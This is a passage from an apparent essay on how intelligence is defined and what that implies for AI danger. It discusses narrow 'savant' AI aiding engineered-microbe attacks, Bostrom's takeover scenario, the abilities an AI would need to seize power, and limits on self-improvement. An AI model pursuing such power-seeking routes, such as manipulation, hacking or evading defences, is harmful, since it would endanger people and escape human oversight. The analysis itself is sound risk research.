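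Some researchers reject comparison more thoroughly. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* contrasts realists, who believe intelligence is a single universal capacity, with pluralists, who believe it is many capacities that can't be compared. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distances and directions they have traveled, a method that would work badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem of finding a good path. A pluralist would answer that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the scientist who describes it. The problem with the pluralist view is that if every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

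The two views also lead researchers to worry about different dangers. Realists tend to regard superintelligence as the main risk and look for a general solution, while pluralists expect various threats that each need a separate solution.

### Danger without all-round superiority

Sotos argues that machines far short of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. He distinguishes a central system, which does the thinking, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories or words. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to have about a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security services.

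Sotos calls software a "savant" if it greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. A person who wanted to cause a catastrophe could use a savant for the technical work and supply everything else. Sotos considers engineered microbes the most pressing example. He also argues that very capable biotechnology savants must exist before any superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biotechnology along with everything else. Strictly, both could arrive at the same time, but it would be surprising if a machine mastered every domain at once.

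Machine X would be especially useful to such a person. If its operator were the best person in the world at learning, the team's scores would be 3.0, 1.0, 2.5 and 2.0. The product would rise from 9 to 15 and the minimum from 0.6 to 1.0, so the team would have almost no weakness. This assumes that the operator takes over at exactly the right moments, which people in the medical trials often failed to do.

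Sotos also tries to calculate how much risk a superintelligence would add. If N people are each able to end civilization, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median time until it ends is

median years = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 people, each with a probability of one in a million, the median time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same probability shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

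These effects are small only if a superintelligence is no more likely to end civilization than one person is. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of doing so each year, about 50,000 times one person's chance. By his formula, adding it to the 3,000 people would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that a world with 50,000 people able to end civilization is both nearer and more likely than software with the goal of killing everyone, but his formula cannot support that forecast.

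Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above beetles, and could foresee and evade any defense. Sotos answers that snakes kill about 100,000 people a year despite their tiny brains, and that a superintelligence would still have to wait for physical things to be built. A plan that required new transmitters all over the world could not succeed until they were built, and people might stop it in the meantime. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect an ASI to face limits on how fast anyone can build things. These limits make defenses worthwhile, but they protect us less against a machine that can do damage with existing equipment.

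### Benthall's critique and the replies

Benthall agrees that danger depends on a few abilities but reaches a more reassuring conclusion. He points out that Bostrom's argument about an intelligence explosion needs far fewer domains than his definition of superintelligence. Bostrom himself lists six that would speed up a machine's rise to power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Benthall then examines prediction, which contributes to most of these, and asks how far a machine could improve it by rewriting itself. He identifies four ways to predict better:

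- **More accurate calculation.** A machine can correct its mistakes, but it can't do better than calculating perfectly.
- **Faster calculation.** The machine can find quicker methods until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- **Better starting assumptions.** The machine has no intelligent way to choose these without data, because they are what it believes before it has learned anything.
- **Better data.** There is no fixed limit here, but the machine has to get the data from the outside world.

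A machine that only rewrites itself would therefore run out of improvements. Benthall also questions Bostrom's model of growth, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Suppose the effort equals the machine's intelligence, I, and the difficulty is always 10. A machine with an intelligence of 10 gains 1 unit a year, and one with 990 gains 99, so growth is exponential. If the difficulty is instead 10 + I, because the easy improvements come first, the same machines gain 0.5 and 0.99 units a year, and no machine ever gains more than 1 unit a year, however intelligent it becomes.

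Benthall says his argument is not decisive, and it has some gaps. A machine that grows steadily can still overtake people, only later. Companies also supply their machines with new hardware and data, so self-improvement doesn't have to happen in isolation. Sotala replies that a machine could get much of the data it needs without acting in the world. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing, and they get feedback by guessing each move before they look at it. A machine could similarly test its understanding of people against recorded conversations. Sotala accepts that physics would probably require new experiments, but thinks mathematics and software security would require very few.

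Recent results suggest that he was right about software security. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The AI also drafted repairs. A machine with this ability could help defenders or attackers without surpassing people in social cognition or long-term memory.

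A goal-based definition is therefore the better guide to danger, provided that it concerns harmful results and takes into account what the machine has access to. The danger test in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has roughly this form. An average over all tasks would be a worse guide, because a machine that could do one catastrophic thing and nothing else would score very low. A definition that requires superiority in every faculty would also miss that machine, and it would classify as dangerous a superintelligence that nobody had connected to anything.

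A faculty profile is still useful for identifying what currently keeps a machine from doing harm. Suppose X could break into most computer networks but learns too slowly to keep up when defenders change their methods. Raising its learning from 0.6 to 1.1 could remove the main obstacle, while doubling its pattern recognition would make little difference, even though the doubling would look like a much larger change on the profile.
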